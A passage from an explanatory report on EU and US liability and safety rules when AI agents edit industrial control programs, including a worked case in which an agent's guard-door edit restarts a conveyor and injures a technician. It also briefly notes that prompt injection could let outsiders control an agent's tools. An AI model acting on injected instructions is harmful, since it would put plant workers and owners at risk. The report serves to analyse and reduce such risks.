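A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine, or for the affected part of a larger installation. It has to assess the risks, compile the technical documents, carry out the conformity assessment and declare that the machine meets the requirements. For a plant with three controls engineers, these steps could take far more work than the edit.

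The results for some of the earlier examples would probably be as follows, assuming that the manufacturer hadn't planned for any of them.

| Edit | Greater risk to people? | Further protection needed? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second belt runs on for two seconds, with enough room for the goods | No | No | No |
| The machine runs faster and needs an additional light curtain, which requires a change to the safety program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
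| A higher torque limit means that the frame needs bracing | Yes | Yes, for strength | Yes |
| The belt restarts as soon as the guard door closes | Yes | No, because the remedy is to restore the old code | Probably not |

The last row shows a weakness of the definition. That edit is the most dangerous of the four, but it probably doesn't make the plant a manufacturer, because the right response is to undo it. The plant still has its duties as an employer. A lawyer could argue that the edit is substantial because it requires a separate reset device. No court has yet decided such a case under the new regulation.

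The Commission's original proposal was broader. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, the test would have been whether an unforeseen change affected the machine's compliance with the essential safety requirements. The guard-door edit would have met that test more easily. Under the final version, plants don't need a new conformity assessment for many small changes, but they have to identify the dangerous ones themselves.

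A plant can also become a manufacturer by connecting machines. Under the regulation, several machines count as one if they are arranged and controlled so that they "function as an integral whole", and a company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer. The earlier request to "add a second conveyor interlocked with the first" might create such an assembly. Whoever approves the agent's plan should consider whether it would, since the code may look the same either way.

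The regulation also requires machines to log interventions and the safety software versions loaded after delivery, and to keep the log for five years after each upload. An agent that works only on the ordinary program wouldn't create entries for safety software, but the plant may still need its own log to show that the safety program didn't change.

### Security duties for the agent and the machine

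The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include engineering software and most networked machines. A cloud service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. The Act therefore likely covers an agent that works through a desktop program and the vendor's cloud.

The manufacturer must assess security risks, ship the product with secure settings, list its software components and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. If attackers exploit a vulnerability, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller report within 72 hours. Prompt injection that lets an outsider control an agent's tools would probably count as a vulnerability, though vendors may disagree because they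 can reduce this weakness but not remove it.

A machine builder has the same duties for its own product. If an agent writes a fixed password into the control program and the builder ships it, the builder is responsible for the vulnerability. A plant that edits a machine for its own use doesn't become a manufacturer under this law, because becoming one requires supplying the modified product to others.

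### US rules

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than the tools their engineers use. Its machine-guarding standard requires employers to protect workers from moving parts. Its lockout standard requires them to isolate a machine from its energy sources during servicing, with an exception for some minor work during production. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't count as isolation, so an interlock in a PLC program can't replace a lock on the power switch. That lock protects a technician even if an agent has damaged the interlock.

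Plants with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals have stricter duties. OSHA's process safety standard requires a written procedure for changes to equipment and technology. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis and its effect on safety, and must inform and train the people affected. Changing an alarm limit or a shutdown condition can fall under this procedure, even if the agent edits only a few lines.

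Other rules depend on the industry. The NERC CIP security standards require operators of important parts of the power grid to authorise and document configuration changes. Drug makers have to validate the computer systems that control production and keep audit trails for electronic records.

An injured American worker usually receives workers' compensation and in return can't sue the employer for negligence. The worker can still sue outside companies, such as the machine builder or the integrator. State law governs these claims, and courts differ on whether software counts as a product.

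### Tracing one injury through the supply chain

Suppose a plant in the EU hires an integrator in 2027 to reduce interruptions on a conveyor. The integrator's engineer asks an agent for help, and the agent makes the guard-door edit from the previous section. A colleague checks that the belt stops when the door opens but doesn't test what happens when the door closes. An engineer signs the change. A week later the door swings shut, the belt restarts and a technician loses two fingers.

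Under the Product Liability Directive, the technician doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can order companies to disclose evidence, and if a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A company may find it hard to rebut a presumption if it doesn't have the change records described earlier to show which version it tested.

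**The machine builder** has a good defence if it can show that the original program was sound, because the defect would then have arisen later and outside its control.

**The integrator** is the most exposed to liability. It supplied the changed program as part of its business, and the directive treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The directive's introduction excludes "the mere source code of software", which it regards as information, but this exclusion is unlikely to help the integrator once the compiled program runs on a controller and moves a belt. The integrator can't avoid liability by blaming the agent, because it chose the tool and delivered the result. The plant could also claim for breach of contract if the work fell below professional standards.

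**The tool vendor** is also a manufacturer, because it makes the agent. The technician would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One mistake doesn't prove that, since customers know that such tools make mistakes. It would be much stronger evidence if the vendor knew the agent repeatedly made the same error with guard doors and hadn't disclosed it.

The vendor would defend itself by citing its warnings that engineers must check the code. Such warnings help the vendor, but courts also consider how it presents its product and how people can be expected to use it, so the technician's lawyer would quote any advertising like Siemens' promise of "immediately usable outputs".

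**The model provider** is the party least directly involved in the injury. If its model counts as a component of the agent, the provider is liable only when a defect in the model made the agent defective. It can argue that the tool vendor chose the instructions, tools and checks around a general-purpose model.

A model provider's contract will usually also pass responsibility to the user. Under OpenAI's general terms of use of December 2024, for example, users had to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Outside Europe, the terms limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months. Tool vendors' own contracts with model providers may differ. Free tool servers often come with open-source licences such as the MIT License, which supplies the software "as is" and excludes the author's liability.

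These clauses don't bind the technician. The directive forbids companies to use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. If several companies are liable, the technician can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then divide the cost among themselves, and their contracts can affect how much each one pays. Developers who supply free, open-source software outside any business activity aren't liable under the directive, so a plant that relies on a hobbyist's tool server may have nobody to recover money from.

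Contract terms matter even more when nobody gets hurt, because the directive doesn't cover lost production or damage to property used only for business. If a faulty edit bends a shaft and costs the plant €80,000, but the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of €3,000, the plant can recover no more than those fees from the vendor. National law may override such a limit, for example after gross negligence. Before buying, a plant should check the limit, whether the vendor will announce model changes, and how long the vendor keeps the logs. The plant should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers AI-written code.

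**The plant owner** is responsible as the technician's employer. EU workplace law requires employers to provide safe equipment and to have it inspected after modifications or other events that could make it unsafe. Hiring an integrator doesn't remove these duties. Compensation rules vary by country. In Germany, the statutory accident insurance pays, and the technician generally can't sue the employer or colleagues unless they caused the injury intentionally. The insurer can try to recover its costs from outside companies such as the integrator, and from the employer if the employer was grossly negligent.

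If the plant's own staff, rather than an integrator, had used the agent, there would be no outside programmer to claim against. The plant would have to show, probably to a safety inspector, that it had assessed the change and that a competent person had tested it.

**The signing engineer** isn't a manufacturer under the directive, and an employer usually bears the cost of an employee's ordinary mistakes. But in many countries prosecutors can charge an individual, though not an agent, with causing injury through negligence. A court would consider what a careful engineer would have checked, and closing the guard door is an obvious test.

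An engineer who signs off a change can also be blamed for other people's failures. If managers gave the engineer ten minutes to approve 400 changed lines, the company organised the work badly, and the record should show that. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend defining everyone's role in advance to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. For the engineer, this means a written list of what the signature covers and the right to refuse to sign when there is no time to test.
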